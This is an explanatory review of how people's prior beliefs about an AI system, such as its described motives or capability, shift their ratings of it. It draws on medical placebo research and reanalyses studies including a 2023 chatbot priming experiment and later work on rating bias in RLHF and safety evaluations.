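# Placebo-like priming effects in human evaluations of AI

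## Placebo effects, expectations and ratings of AI

People's beliefs about an AI system before they use it affect how they rate it afterwards. Suppose a researcher tells one person that a chatbot cares about its users, and tells another that the same chatbot is trying to manipulate them. After ten minutes with it, the first person will probably trust it more than the second. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, and the participants who saw a caring motive in the AI also found it more empathetic and better at its job.

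Medical researchers have faced the same difficulty for decades. A patient may feel better after taking a pill because of the drug or because they believe in it, and nobody can tell which from the patient's report alone. Most of the terms used to discuss the AI case, and much of the evidence on the size of these effects, come from medical research.

### The basic terms

An expectancy effect occurs when a person's expectations change what they report, do or experience. The change need not be good or bad. For example, someone who has heard that a chatbot is formal may write to it in full sentences. A placebo effect is an expectancy effect in which an inert or unchanged treatment seems to help, or does help, as when a sugar pill eases a headache. A nocebo effect is the harmful counterpart, as when a patient reads a list of side effects, takes the same sugar pill and feels sick.

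In AI research, the equivalent of a sugar pill is a sham AI, a system that participants believe is helping them but that does nothing. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave a sham AI to people solving word puzzles, who expected to do better with it. More often, researchers use a real system and change only what participants are told. A priming statement describes the AI to participants before they use it and is meant to shape what they believe about it. A source label is shorter and states who or what produced a text, such as "human", "AI" or a model's name.

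Demand characteristics are cues from which participants infer what the researcher hopes to find, and so answer accordingly. Unlike placebo effects, they work through beliefs about the study rather than the treatment. A participant who felt no warmth from a chatbot might still give it six out of seven for empathy because the introduction emphasized empathy and the questionnaire then asked about it.

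The classic account is by Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*. Orne wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. Each participant gave up their watch and got a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to a sheet. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before the participants did. In a second version, participants had instructions on cards to tear every finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one, and they still kept going for hours. Afterwards they said it must have been an endurance test or something similar. Orne admits that these were informal pilots with three or four people per group, but his interpretation has lasted. He argued that participants want to be a "good subject", so they work out what the study is for and try to help it along.

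It is harder to say how much this distorts results. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effect sizes from 52 studies that deliberately varied such cues. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by a small amount, 0.21 standard deviations, but the expected range for a new study ran from 0.89 towards the hypothesis to 0.46 against it. Orne had suspected that people who see too plainly what the researcher wants may lean the other way in order to be honest. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) replicated five political science designs with over 12,000 participants and argue that online survey experiments are robust to the problem. This is somewhat reassuring for online ratings of AI, though a political survey is not much like a conversation with a product that the experimenter has just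 praised.

Corneille and Lush argue in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* that demand effects can be real, as placebo effects are, rather than faked. A participant who picks up the hypothesis may fake the response, imagine it, or actually come to have the experience that the situation seems to call for. So someone who reports feeling cared for because the study seemed to call for it might really feel cared for. Asking participants afterwards does not settle which of these happened. In one experiment they describe, participants heard the hypothesis at the start, but none admitted to knowing it when interviewed at the end.

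### Where expectations come from

Kosch and colleagues list three main sources of placebo effects. The most obvious is verbal information, such as a doctor's explanation or an experimenter's instructions. Another is conditioning, in which a person who has often relaxed after taking a pill may relax after an inert one. People also learn by watching someone else improve. For AI, the equivalents would be the introduction on the first screen of a study, a few years of using chatbots, and a colleague's impressive demonstration (or a widely shared screenshot of a blunder). The researcher writes only the introduction, and participants arrive with the other influences, so they have expectations even when an evaluation includes no priming statement.

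The effect of praise on a score can depend on the quality of what is being rated. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Michalco and others, who showed players good, neutral or bad ratings of a video game before they played it. Good ratings raised the players' own scores when the game lived up to them. When the game was not enjoyable, the players who had expected a good one rated it more harshly.

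What a person expects also matters. The psychologist Irving Kirsch proposed response expectancy theory in 1985 and reviews it in *Response Expectancy and the Placebo Effect* (2018). He distinguishes stimulus expectancies, which are about something outside the person (for instance, that a chatbot's answers will be accurate), from response expectancies, which are about the person's own reaction (for instance, that they will feel calmer after talking to it). Kirsch holds that both can change experience, but that response expectancies do so more strongly and wear off less easily when events contradict them. If that carries over to AI, telling users "you will feel supported" should affect their ratings more than telling them "this model scores well on medical questions". The effect should also last longer, because users can check an answer against a textbook but have no comparable way to check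 a feeling.

### Why self-reports move more than measurements

Most early estimates of the placebo effect were too large because researchers compared patients in a drug trial's placebo group before and after treatment and credited the placebo with the whole improvement. But many illnesses get better on their own. People also tend to enter trials when their symptoms are at their worst, so the next measurement is likely to be milder even without treatment (regression to the mean). Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2001), in *Is the Placebo Powerless?*, therefore used only trials that had randomly assigned some patients to a placebo and others to no treatment, and most of the supposed effect disappeared.

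Their largest update, *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions* (2010), covers 202 trials and 60 conditions. For outcomes on a continuous scale, placebos improved what patients reported by 0.26 standard deviations and what observers reported by 0.13. In the 2004 update the gap had been wider, 0.30 against 0.10. Yes-or-no outcomes showed no such gap. The more revealing comparison splits the observers' measurements by how much the patient has to do with them:

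| Type of outcome | Example | Benefit of placebo over no treatment, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's own report | Pain | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) |
| Observer's report, patient must cooperate | Forced breathing test | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.41) |
| Observer's report, no cooperation needed | Swelling | 0.12 (−0.05 to 0.29) |
| Laboratory value | Blood sugar | −0.16 (−0.30 to −0.01) |

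Placebo effects depend less on who records a measurement than on whether the patient can influence it. A machine records the result of a breathing test, for example, but the patient can still change that result by blowing harder or softer.

There are two explanations for this pattern, and the trials cannot fully separate them. One is biased reporting. Blinding, which means keeping participants or raters from knowing which condition they are in, is impossible here because untreated patients know they got nothing. Patients who got a placebo may say it helped out of politeness. For this reason, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche doubt how much of the effect on patients' reports is real. The other explanation is that expectation changes the experience itself but has little effect on blood chemistry. Wager (2005) argued from behavioural and brain-imaging studies that placebos act most strongly on the subjective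 experience of pain, and earlier researchers had traced part of placebo pain relief to the body's own opioids. Both explanations are probably partly true.

Two later papers replied to the reviews. Meissner, Distel and Mitzdorf (2007), in *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters*, re-sorted trials from the 2004 update by type of outcome. They found that placebos improved physical measures such as blood pressure by 0.22 standard deviations, while biochemical ones such as cholesterol got slightly worse. They suggest that people can sense their breathing or heartbeat and learn from small improvements, but can't feel their cholesterol. Howick, Friedemann and colleagues (2013), in *Are Treatments More Effective than Placebos?*, objected to calling the effects small without asking "compared with what?" They included the real treatments from the same trials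 and found that, on continuous outcomes, placebos beat no treatment by about as much as the treatments beat the placebos. A placebo effect of 0.2 or 0.3 may therefore be at least as large as the effect of the product being tested.

More recent work keeps finding the same split between self-reported and objective outcomes. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch et al., 2025) pooled 60 trials in which patients or volunteers knew they were taking a placebo. Self-reports still improved by 0.39 standard deviations, while objective outcomes changed by 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants in most of these trials also heard that placebos are powerful, which gave them a new reason to expect improvement. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that warning raters about expectancy effects will eliminate them.

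Expectations can also affect physical performance, though the size of the effect varies widely. *Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Motor Performance* (2025) brings together 13 reviews, with pooled effects on measured performance ranging from 0.09 to 0.93 standard deviations, though one review found no effect. Performance depends on effort, which depends on what people think they can achieve. This suggests that in evaluations of AI, expectations are most likely to affect ratings of trust or helpfulness, but can also affect, to a lesser extent, scores on tasks that people do with the AI's help.

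### Not the priming that failed to replicate

Readers who know some psychology may reasonably distrust the word "priming". In the best-known experiment on social priming, participants solved word puzzles containing words about old age and then supposedly walked more slowly down a corridor, without knowing why. When Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012, participants walked slower or faster depending on what the experimenter expected the words to do, according to Corneille and Lush's summary. Klein and colleagues (2012) reviewed methods sections in two leading psychology journals and found that authors rarely recorded anything about experimenters' expectations or demand characteristics.

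A priming statement about an AI plainly describes what the participant is about to judge. The old-age experiment instead needed a faint cue to change an unrelated behaviour without the participant noticing the link. People read the priming statement, remember it and use it, much as they use a restaurant review. Researchers can also ask whether participants took it in and believed it, which is called a manipulation check. It is unsurprising that information about a product influences opinions of it, and doubts about the walking-speed claim do not undermine this.

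Some of the problems with priming research also apply to ratings of AI. In the 2012 walking study, the experimenters' expectations seem to have produced the effect. Demand characteristics are a bigger concern in AI studies, because an open statement such as "this AI cares about you" reveals the hypothesis far more readily than words hidden in a puzzle.

### Placebo studies and placebo-controlled studies

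Kosch and colleagues borrow from medicine a distinction between two types of study that are easily confused because their names are similar. A placebo study compares a sham system with a baseline, usually no system at all, to estimate the effect of expectation alone. A placebo-controlled study compares the sham with the working system to estimate what the system adds beyond expectation. A typical user study compares the new system with the baseline, so its result combines the effects of expectation and function.

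Suppose people rate their own work at 5.0 without help, 5.6 with a sham AI and 6.0 with the real one. The usual study compares the real AI with no help and would report a gain of 1.0. A placebo study would find that 0.6 of that gain occurs without any working AI, and a placebo-controlled study would attribute the remaining 0.4 to the system. A trial with all three groups would give all of these figures, and nearly all the trials in the 2010 placebo review had this design.

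Subtracting the sham's effect from the real treatment's works only if people believe in both equally. This is fairly easy to arrange with pills but often not with software, because participants can frequently tell which system they are using, as Kosch and colleagues point out. They also note that placebo controls are not the norm in research on human-machine interfaces. In *Evaluating Interactive AI*, Villa, Welsch and Denisova (2024) set up a conference workshop to teach researchers how to add them.

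In the chatbot experiment with the caring and manipulative descriptions, all participants use the same working system, not a sham, and only the priming statement differs. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from the statement and does not measure how good the chatbot is.

### Where human ratings are used

A major use of human ratings is training AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices, called preference data, and use them to train a reward model, which scores any response by predicting how much people will like it. They then train the AI to produce responses that score highly. A belief that raises the rater's opinion of both responses equally should mostly cancel out, since the rater only chooses between them, but a belief about only one response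 does not. If raters can see that one response comes from a famous model and favour it for that reason, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to responses that resemble that model's writing.

Safety researchers also run experiments on people. Some measure how far a chatbot can shift people's opinions, or whether people catch the mistakes in its answers. Others, called uplift trials, give some participants access to an AI and others only ordinary tools such as web search, then compare how well they do the same task, such as planning a laboratory procedure. Like untreated patients, participants without the AI usually know what they are missing and may try less hard as a result, which makes the AI look more dangerous than it is. But participants who have heard that the model is unreliable may ignore its good advice, which can make a model that could help someone do harm appear safe.

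## Deciding which effect the evaluation should estimate

When a company tells participants which of two chatbots is new, that information may account for part of the difference in their ratings. Whether the evaluation should exclude this effect depends on what the company wants to know, so an evaluator should establish that goal before choosing a design.

### The result as a function of model and belief

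Let Y(m, b) be the recorded result, such as a rating or test score, when a person uses model m while holding belief b about it. In principle, each person has a value of Y for every combination of model and belief. But someone who first used the new model believing it was advanced can't use it for the first time again believing it was ordinary, so researchers compare averages across groups.

In *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination*, Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski (2023) describe vaccine trials in nearly the same way. One variable records whether a person received the vaccine, and another records what the person heard about it. AI researchers likewise control the message directly and the belief only indirectly. If a participant reads "this is our most advanced model" and doubts it, their b differs from the one the researcher intended.

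An evaluator can then estimate any of these quantities:

- **The model effect at a fixed belief**, Y(new, b) − Y(old, b), is the change in results when the model changes and people believe the same thing about both.
- **The belief effect with a fixed model**, Y(m, advanced) − Y(m, plain), is the change when only the description changes.
- **The combined effect**, Y(new, advanced) − Y(old, plain), is the change when a new model arrives with its own publicity.

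The combined effect can be smaller than the model effect. Stensrud and colleagues note that people who know they are vaccinated may have more contact with others, which offsets some of the vaccine's protection.

Here is an invented example, in which four groups of people rate a chatbot on a seven-point scale:

| | Plain description | Described as advanced | Belief effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
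| New model | 4.3 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Model effect | 0.3 | 0.5 | |

The naive comparison sets the new model with its publicity (5.1) against the old model without any (4.0), a gain of 1.1. Under a plain description, the new model scores 0.3 higher than the old one, and describing the old model as advanced raises its rating by 0.6. Together these effects account for 0.9 of the gain. The remaining 0.2 is the interaction: the advanced description raises the new model's rating by 0.8 but the old model's by only 0.6. That might happen if people who expect more from a chatbot give it harder tasks, and only the new model can do them. Evaluators can't calculate this split from the 4.0 and the 5.1 alone, but they can with a two-by-two design, which tests both models under both descriptions.

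It is unclear whether the new model or the belief should get credit for the 0.2 interaction. Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues argue in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects* (2015) that an interaction counts towards a treatment's value because nobody can have it without the treatment. On that view, the new model is worth 0.5. But nobody can have the interaction without the belief either, so the same reasoning would credit advertising with 0.8. The two figures add up to 1.3, more than the whole gain, because both include the 0.2. Each is right for a different decision. Switching to the new model gains 0.5 if the company will advertise whichever model it releases, and advertising gains 0.8 if the company has already decided to release the new model.

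In medicine, a treatment and patients' expectations of receiving it can interact in either direction. Chassang and colleagues compared antidepressant trials that gave patients a 50% chance of receiving the drug with trials that gave them a 65 to 70% chance. Paroxetine had no clear effect by itself, but it worked better among patients with the higher odds, by 3.4 points on a 40-point depression scale. This is suggestive at best, because there were only three paroxetine trials and their patients may have differed in other ways.

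*Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* (Lund, Vase and colleagues, 2014) found the opposite in a proper four-cell experiment. The researchers injected painful salt water into volunteers' jaw muscles, with or without a painkiller, and varied what they told the volunteers. The separate effects of the secretly given painkiller and the placebo added up to a pain reduction of 6,279 units, but a painkiller that people knew about reduced pain by only 5,455. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Still, something similar could easily happen with ratings of AI. If a flattering description already raises a chatbot's rating to 6 out of 7, a better model has little room to score higher.

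Sometimes the belief effect is close to zero. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to do better with a computer mouse when they thought AI was supporting it, but neither their performance nor their later ratings improved. In such cases, the combined effect is about the same as the model effect.

Blinding leaves participants believing that they may have either model, which is a third value of b. *Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour* (2026) gives this uncertainty its own value, separate from believing oneself protected or unprotected. This uncertainty can substantially affect a study's results. Chassang and colleagues imagine an antidepressant that works by easing social anxiety, and so helps only patients who go out and meet people. If patients with a 50% chance of getting the drug all stay at home,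 a perfectly blinded trial will find that the drug has no effect.

### How a belief changes the result

A user's belief about the AI can change their answer on the scale, their conversation with the AI, or their effort and state. The change is a measurement error only if it affects the answer alone.

Two people may have equally useful conversations, yet the one who expected an advanced model rates theirs 6 and the other rates theirs 5. If the researcher wants the rating to measure usefulness, the extra point is an error. It is hard to know how often this happens. For pain, *Contextual effects* equates the average placebo effect to about five points on a 100-point scale, which the average patient would probably not notice. Researchers found no discernible effect when patients could only answer yes or no, but they had only six such trials, compared with 60 that used a continuous scale. This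 pattern would appear if patients reported slightly less pain than they felt, but also if their pain really did decrease slightly.

Belief also changes what people type, and therefore what the model replies. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models after seeing a web page that either identified it correctly or presented it as a better or worse model. One of the tasks was to invent funny acronyms. People with an oversold model sent more and shorter messages, and they submitted acronyms close to the model's wording. People with an undersold model wrote longer messages and contributed more of the ideas. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had used, and the description had no detectable effect on it. But an AI judge scored the work, and its scores correlated only about 0.3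 with those of human raters (who agreed with each other no better), so the study could have missed a small effect.

Changes like these are real and visible in the chat logs, but the belief causes them. An evaluator who wants to estimate the model effect should therefore give both groups the same description.

People given the same description of a model may still write different prompts depending on which model they use. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with an image generator, without telling them which one they had. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people with the older DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people adjusting their prompts to what the better model could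 do. The whole improvement counts as a model effect, because both groups started with the same belief, but a benchmark with fixed prompts would have missed about half of it.

Finally, a belief can change how hard people try or how they feel. In *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014) gave Tanzanian farmers either modern or traditional cowpea seeds. In an early version of the paper, farmers who knew which type they had received harvested 9.9 kg from modern seeds and 7.2 kg from traditional ones. Farmers who did not know harvested 9.4 kg from traditional seeds, so perhaps farmers who knew their seeds were traditional put in less effort.

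The economist Berk Özler questioned this result in the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*. By his calculation, the researchers had left out more than half of the farmers, who had harvested nothing from their seeds. If those harvests are counted as zero, the traditional seeds yielded about 3.5 kg whether or not farmers knew the seeds were traditional.

So the seed study is weak evidence that effort explains the difference. When effort does change, though, the resulting effect is real. Someone who expects good help from an AI may work longer on a hard problem and solve it, and someone who expects comfort may actually become calmer.

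### Whether expectations are part of the product

Real users know which chatbot they are using, so there is a case for telling participants too. A similar dispute over blinding arose in Paris in the 1780s, when Franz Mesmer was treating patients with "animal magnetism". Mesmer proposed openly comparing his patients with those of ordinary doctors. A royal commission instead used blinded tests to check whether animal magnetism existed, and found no evidence that it did.

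The James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* uses this case to illustrate a distinction that the statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch drew in 1967. An explanatory trial tests how a treatment works, so researchers try to eliminate differences in belief. A pragmatic trial helps people choose between treatments as patients will receive them in practice, so belief counts as part of the treatment.

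For AI, the pragmatic argument runs as follows:

1. An evaluation should predict what will happen when people use the product.
2. Those people will have beliefs about it, from its name, its price and its publicity.
3. Their beliefs will change their results.
4. The beliefs come with the product, since nobody will use it without them.
5. So the evaluation should include the effect of belief, and a blinded one describes a situation that will never occur.

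The second premise is hard to deny. Axelrod, Obolski and Nevo (2025), in *Nonparametric bounds for vaccine effects in randomized trials*, point out that even a perfectly blinded trial may estimate the wrong quantity for real use, because people outside trials know whether they are vaccinated. Özler makes the same point about the cowpeas, since no government would hand out seeds without saying what they were. *Research objectives and general considerations for pragmatic clinical trials of pain treatments* accepts that blinding may be inappropriate for many pragmatic questions, and *Real-world evidence* argues that blinding heavily compromises a pragmatic trial. The third premise is often true, though the computer mouse is an exception.

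The first premise is true only for some purposes. If the company wants to forecast how satisfied users will be in the week of the launch, and the study's description resembles the real publicity, the argument works. The company then needs the 1.1 figure, and blinding would make the forecast worse.

The fourth premise fails when an evaluation compares models, because a company can move publicity from one model to another. In the invented example, the old model scores 4.6 when described as advanced, and the new model scores 4.3 with a plain description, so anyone could reverse the ranking by swapping the descriptions. Chassang and colleagues similarly exclude the effect of behaviour alone from a drug's value, because patients could get that effect without the drug. This is compatible with belief always being present in practice. *Estimating Causal Treatment Effects in Placebo-Controlled Randomized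 Clinical Trials* (2026) treats expectation-driven improvement as part of the real-world use of any active medicine, but still tries to separate it from the drug's own effect.

The argument also fails when developers train on the ratings, because training can change a model's replies but not what the raters had heard about the model. If developers trained a reward model on the ratings of 4.0 and 5.1, more than half of the difference would not come from the two models' replies, and the reward model might learn to give higher scores to the better-advertised model's style.

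Favourable beliefs about a model can make a safety evaluation misleading. People who have heard that a chatbot passed strict safety tests may check its answers less carefully, much as vaccinated people may take fewer precautions. They could then rate it as safer while missing more of its mistakes. A regulator estimating harm in a known group of users at a known time needs the combined effect, because that harm depends on what those users believe. But a claim that a model is safe should also cover people who trust it too much or too little, so the evaluator needs results at several values of b, including unfavourable ones.

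### Beliefs outside the study

Even a forecast of satisfaction at launch can go wrong if participants and users have different beliefs about the model. Morabito and colleagues recruited American online workers who had each completed more than 100 earlier studies and who learned about the model from a single page of capability scores. Customers may have paid for the product, read about it for weeks and heard a colleague complain about it. Özler warns that results from an open trial may not apply where people have different beliefs about the technology.

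Beliefs also change with use. In Morabito and colleagues' study, the oversold group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before starting, and the undersold group rated theirs at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. These ratings came from a single session, so they don't show how beliefs would change over several months.

Disappointment may eventually outweigh the benefit of the publicity. In the same experiment, people lowered their opinion of a model that fell short of their expectations, and the quality of the work they produced with it did not predict how their opinion changed. Kosch and colleagues cite earlier research in which disappointed expectations could be the main reason people rejected a new technology. In the invented example, if users of the new model came to see it as ordinary and the old model's rating stayed at 4.0, the new model's lead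 would shrink from 1.1 to 0.3. If they felt misled, the lead could shrink further. A company that wants to predict how many subscribers will renew should therefore ask the same people again after a few months.

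## Telling participants what the AI intends

In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu, Ed Finn and Pattie Maes published the best-known test of how an AI's described motives affect its ratings, *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. Pataranutaporn told ASU News in *Friend or foe?* that the sugar pill had inspired the experiment.

### Three descriptions of one chatbot

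The researchers asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for up to half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Before the conversation, each person read one of three statements about the chatbot. As paraphrased in Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says*, one described it as an ordinary text-completion program with no motives, another as an AI trained to have empathy, and the third as a manipulative AI that would act nice only to sell a service.

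Of the 310 people, 160 talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The other 150 talked to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. Both systems are now very old, and there seems to be no direct replication on a current model.

Afterwards, people rated the chatbot from 1 to 7. These are the averages for GPT-3, by the statement they had read:

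| Rating | No motive | Manipulative | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| Empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| Effective in giving mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| Generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.96 |

Compared with the no-motive statement, the caring one raised empathy by 1.09 points and effectiveness by 0.87, while the manipulative one lowered them by only 0.27 and 0.07. The manipulative statement had the larger effect on trust, lowering it by 0.78, while the caring one raised it by 0.54. With just over 50 people in each group, these imbalances could easily be chance. The wording may also have contributed, because someone who expects a chatbot to act nice for selfish reasons can find it nice and still not trust it.

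The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the chatbot's general helpfulness (p = 0.13), how repetitive it was, or how often it talked nonsense. So the statements mainly affected opinions about the chatbot's character and people's relationship with it. Participants given the caring statement had also been led to expect empathy, so empathy is the rating most obviously open to demand characteristics.

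The supplement compares the three GPT-3 groups on 22 measures and reports no correction for running so many tests. Eleven of the results were below p = 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one, so the statements clearly had some effect, but it is harder to tell which individual results to believe. Dividing the threshold by 22 to correct for the number of tests leaves only trust (p = 0.0005) and empathy (p = 0.0004) significant. That correction is harsh because the questions overlap a lot, but the result for effective advice (p = 0.019) is still much less secure than the other two.

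With ELIZA, the ratings of trust, empathy and effectiveness did not change significantly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that priming works better with a more sophisticated AI. This is plausible, though ELIZA was so bad that people rated its advice at about 1.2 out of 7 whatever they had read, which left little room for a negative statement to lower the rating. The caring statement could have raised it but didn't. People who had read that ELIZA cared also reported more frustration than those who had read that it was manipulative (14.4 against 11.4 on a 20-point scale). They may have been disappointed, like the players who saw good reviews of a bad video game.

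*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied the chatbot's behavior instead of its description, instructing Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised trust by 0.60 on a seven-point scale, close to the 0.54 that Pataranutaporn and colleagues got from describing the AI as caring. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised it by 2.31. The two studies used different models, tasks and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a description can affect trust about as much as a real change in tone and much less than a real change in ability.

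### What people concluded for themselves

After the chat, the researchers also asked people what they thought the chatbot's motive was. Differences among the GPT-3 users are much larger when they are grouped by their answers than by the statement they had read beforehand. Average trust was 5.17 among those who thought the chatbot was caring, 4.37 among those who saw no motive and 2.38 among those who thought it was manipulative. The 2.79-point gap between care and manipulation is about twice the gap between the groups who had read that the chatbot was caring or manipulative (1.32). Even ratings of general helpfulness differ significantly when users are grouped by their answers.

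The paper's abstract leads with this second comparison, but it can't show that belief caused the ratings. The statements were assigned at random, so the three assigned groups should have been alike on average before the chat. But participants chose which motive to report, and they did so after the conversation. Someone who got poor answers may have disliked the chatbot and concluded that it was manipulative. Someone who distrusts all AI would probably report a bad motive and give low ratings too. Either would produce a large gap in trust even if the statements had no effect.

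The supplement contains signs of this. People who saw the chatbot as manipulative said more often that it talked nonsense (3.81 out of 7, against 2.40 among those who saw it as caring). This rating hardly differed between the groups who had read different statements. People who saw the chatbot as manipulative were also less likely to say that the statement had influenced them than those who saw it as caring. Many of them may simply have had a bad conversation.

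The difference between the assigned groups measures the effect of telling participants what the AI intends. It probably understates the effect of believing the description, since many participants didn't believe it.

It is unclear how many participants believed the manipulative statement. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 44% of those who read it believed it, against 88% for the caring statement and 79% for the neutral one. According to Scientific American, most people in all three groups had the kind of experience they had been led to expect. Neither account fits the supplement. Since every rating is a whole number, only certain group sizes can produce a given set of averages, and the averages for people who saw manipulation in GPT-3 fit a group of 16. The same method gives 52 people who had read the manipulative statement. Even if all 16 were among those 52, at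 most 31% believed the statement. Including the ELIZA users raises this limit to 33%.

By the same arithmetic, about 78 people thought the GPT-3 chatbot was caring, although only 54 had read that it was. So at least 24 people thought so after reading something else. Liu told MIT News that the negative statement was "priming them to form their own opinion", which fits these numbers well. The numbers fit less well with Finn's remark to ASU News that trust is very hard to regain after a bad start, since at least 36 of the 52 people who started with a warning did not end up thinking the chatbot was manipulative.

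### The feedback loop

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also claim that a user and a chatbot can reinforce the user's belief during a conversation. It would work like this:

1. A person believes that the chatbot cares about them.
2. They write to it in a friendlier way.
3. The language model continues the conversation in a similar tone, so its replies get friendlier.
4. The person takes the friendly replies as evidence that it cares and becomes friendlier still.

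If participants believed the AI was trying to manipulate them, the same process would make both sides colder. The second step is quite plausible, since Morabito and colleagues found that descriptions of a model's ability changed how people wrote to it. The third is also plausible, because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. But for this to be a loop, the tone would have to keep moving in the same direction after a friendly start.

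To test this, the researchers scored the tone of every message with two standard programs, VADER and TextBlob, and fitted a straight line through the scores over the course of the conversations. A positive slope means that messages became more positive. These are the results for GPT-3:

| Motive the person perceived | Who wrote the messages | Slope, VADER | Slope, TextBlob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | Chatbot | +0.0010 (p = 0.06) | +0.0007 (p = 0.04) |
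| Caring | Person | +0.00003 (p = 0.94) | −0.0003 (p = 0.35) |
| Manipulative | Chatbot | −0.0018 (p = 0.03) | −0.0017 (p = 0.001) |
| Manipulative | Person | −0.0022 (p = 0.001) | −0.0019 (p = 0.0003) |

The decline among people who saw the AI as manipulative is fairly clear, and it appears on both sides of the conversation with both programs. The rise among people who saw it as caring is less clear. The chatbot's messages became slightly more positive, but the people's own messages stayed about as positive as they began, so there is no sign of the fourth step. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who think the AI is caring "become more positive toward it". They may have been warmer from the first message, but the slopes don't show them getting warmer during the conversation.

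Even the decline is small. The strongest correlation between a message's position and its tone was −0.18, so position accounted for about 3% of the variation. Over a typical conversation, the tone fell by at most about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The p-values are also probably too low. They match an analysis that counted about 400 messages from 16 people as separate observations, even though one irritable person can supply dozens of them. The later part of the line also depends on the people who had the longest conversations.

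The larger problem is that people sorted themselves into these groups too. A conversation that goes badly will become more negative, and the person may then say the chatbot was manipulative. That would produce the same downward slope without a loop. Comparing the slopes between the randomly assigned groups would be a better test, because a bad conversation can't change which statement somebody read beforehand. Researchers could also send the same model a fixed set of friendly messages and a fixed set of hostile ones, to measure how much of the change in tone comes from the model.

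### Companions and sentient machines

Other researchers have told participants what an AI is rather than what it intends. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed people a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. All 470 participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

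The companion video raised the average rating from 2.40 to 2.76 out of 7. Ratings of emotional and cognitive capacities each rose by about half a point, but ratings of physical ones such as tiredness did not change. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the video, so people were not just repeating what they had heard. The result replicated in a second experiment with 604 new participants nine months later.

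People who saw the companion video trusted the output of language models less than people who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77), whereas the chatbot described as caring in the 2023 experiment seemed more trustworthy. These findings don't contradict each other, because the video was about language models in general and the trust question was about their output. But an evaluator can't assume that a warmer description will raise every rating.

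The second experiment also measured behaviour by having people answer hard factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. The researchers had written Theta's answers in advance using GPT-4o. Some answers were wrong, and some contradicted themselves. Overall, the videos did not change how often people agreed with Theta, but people who had seen the machine video were less likely to agree with self-contradictory answers. A little experience with Theta seems to have undone some of the companion video's effect. Among people who had seen that video, those who had already used Theta's answers rated language models' cognitive capacities lower than those who had not (5.41 against 5.83).

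Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, had 2,702 people across four experiments read about an imaginary office assistant, Corion, instead of talking with an AI. In the autonomous version, Corion turns itself on when a breeze cools the room and decides to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, it feels intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion could do neither, and in the last two experiments the researchers tested every combination of autonomy and sentience.

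People accepted these descriptions almost completely. They rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 after reading that it was autonomous and at 12 after reading that it wasn't. By contrast, a third or fewer believed the manipulative statement in 2023. The difference is probably because readers of a story never meet a chatbot that might contradict it. Vignettes like this are therefore a poor guide to how well a priming statement will work before a real conversation.

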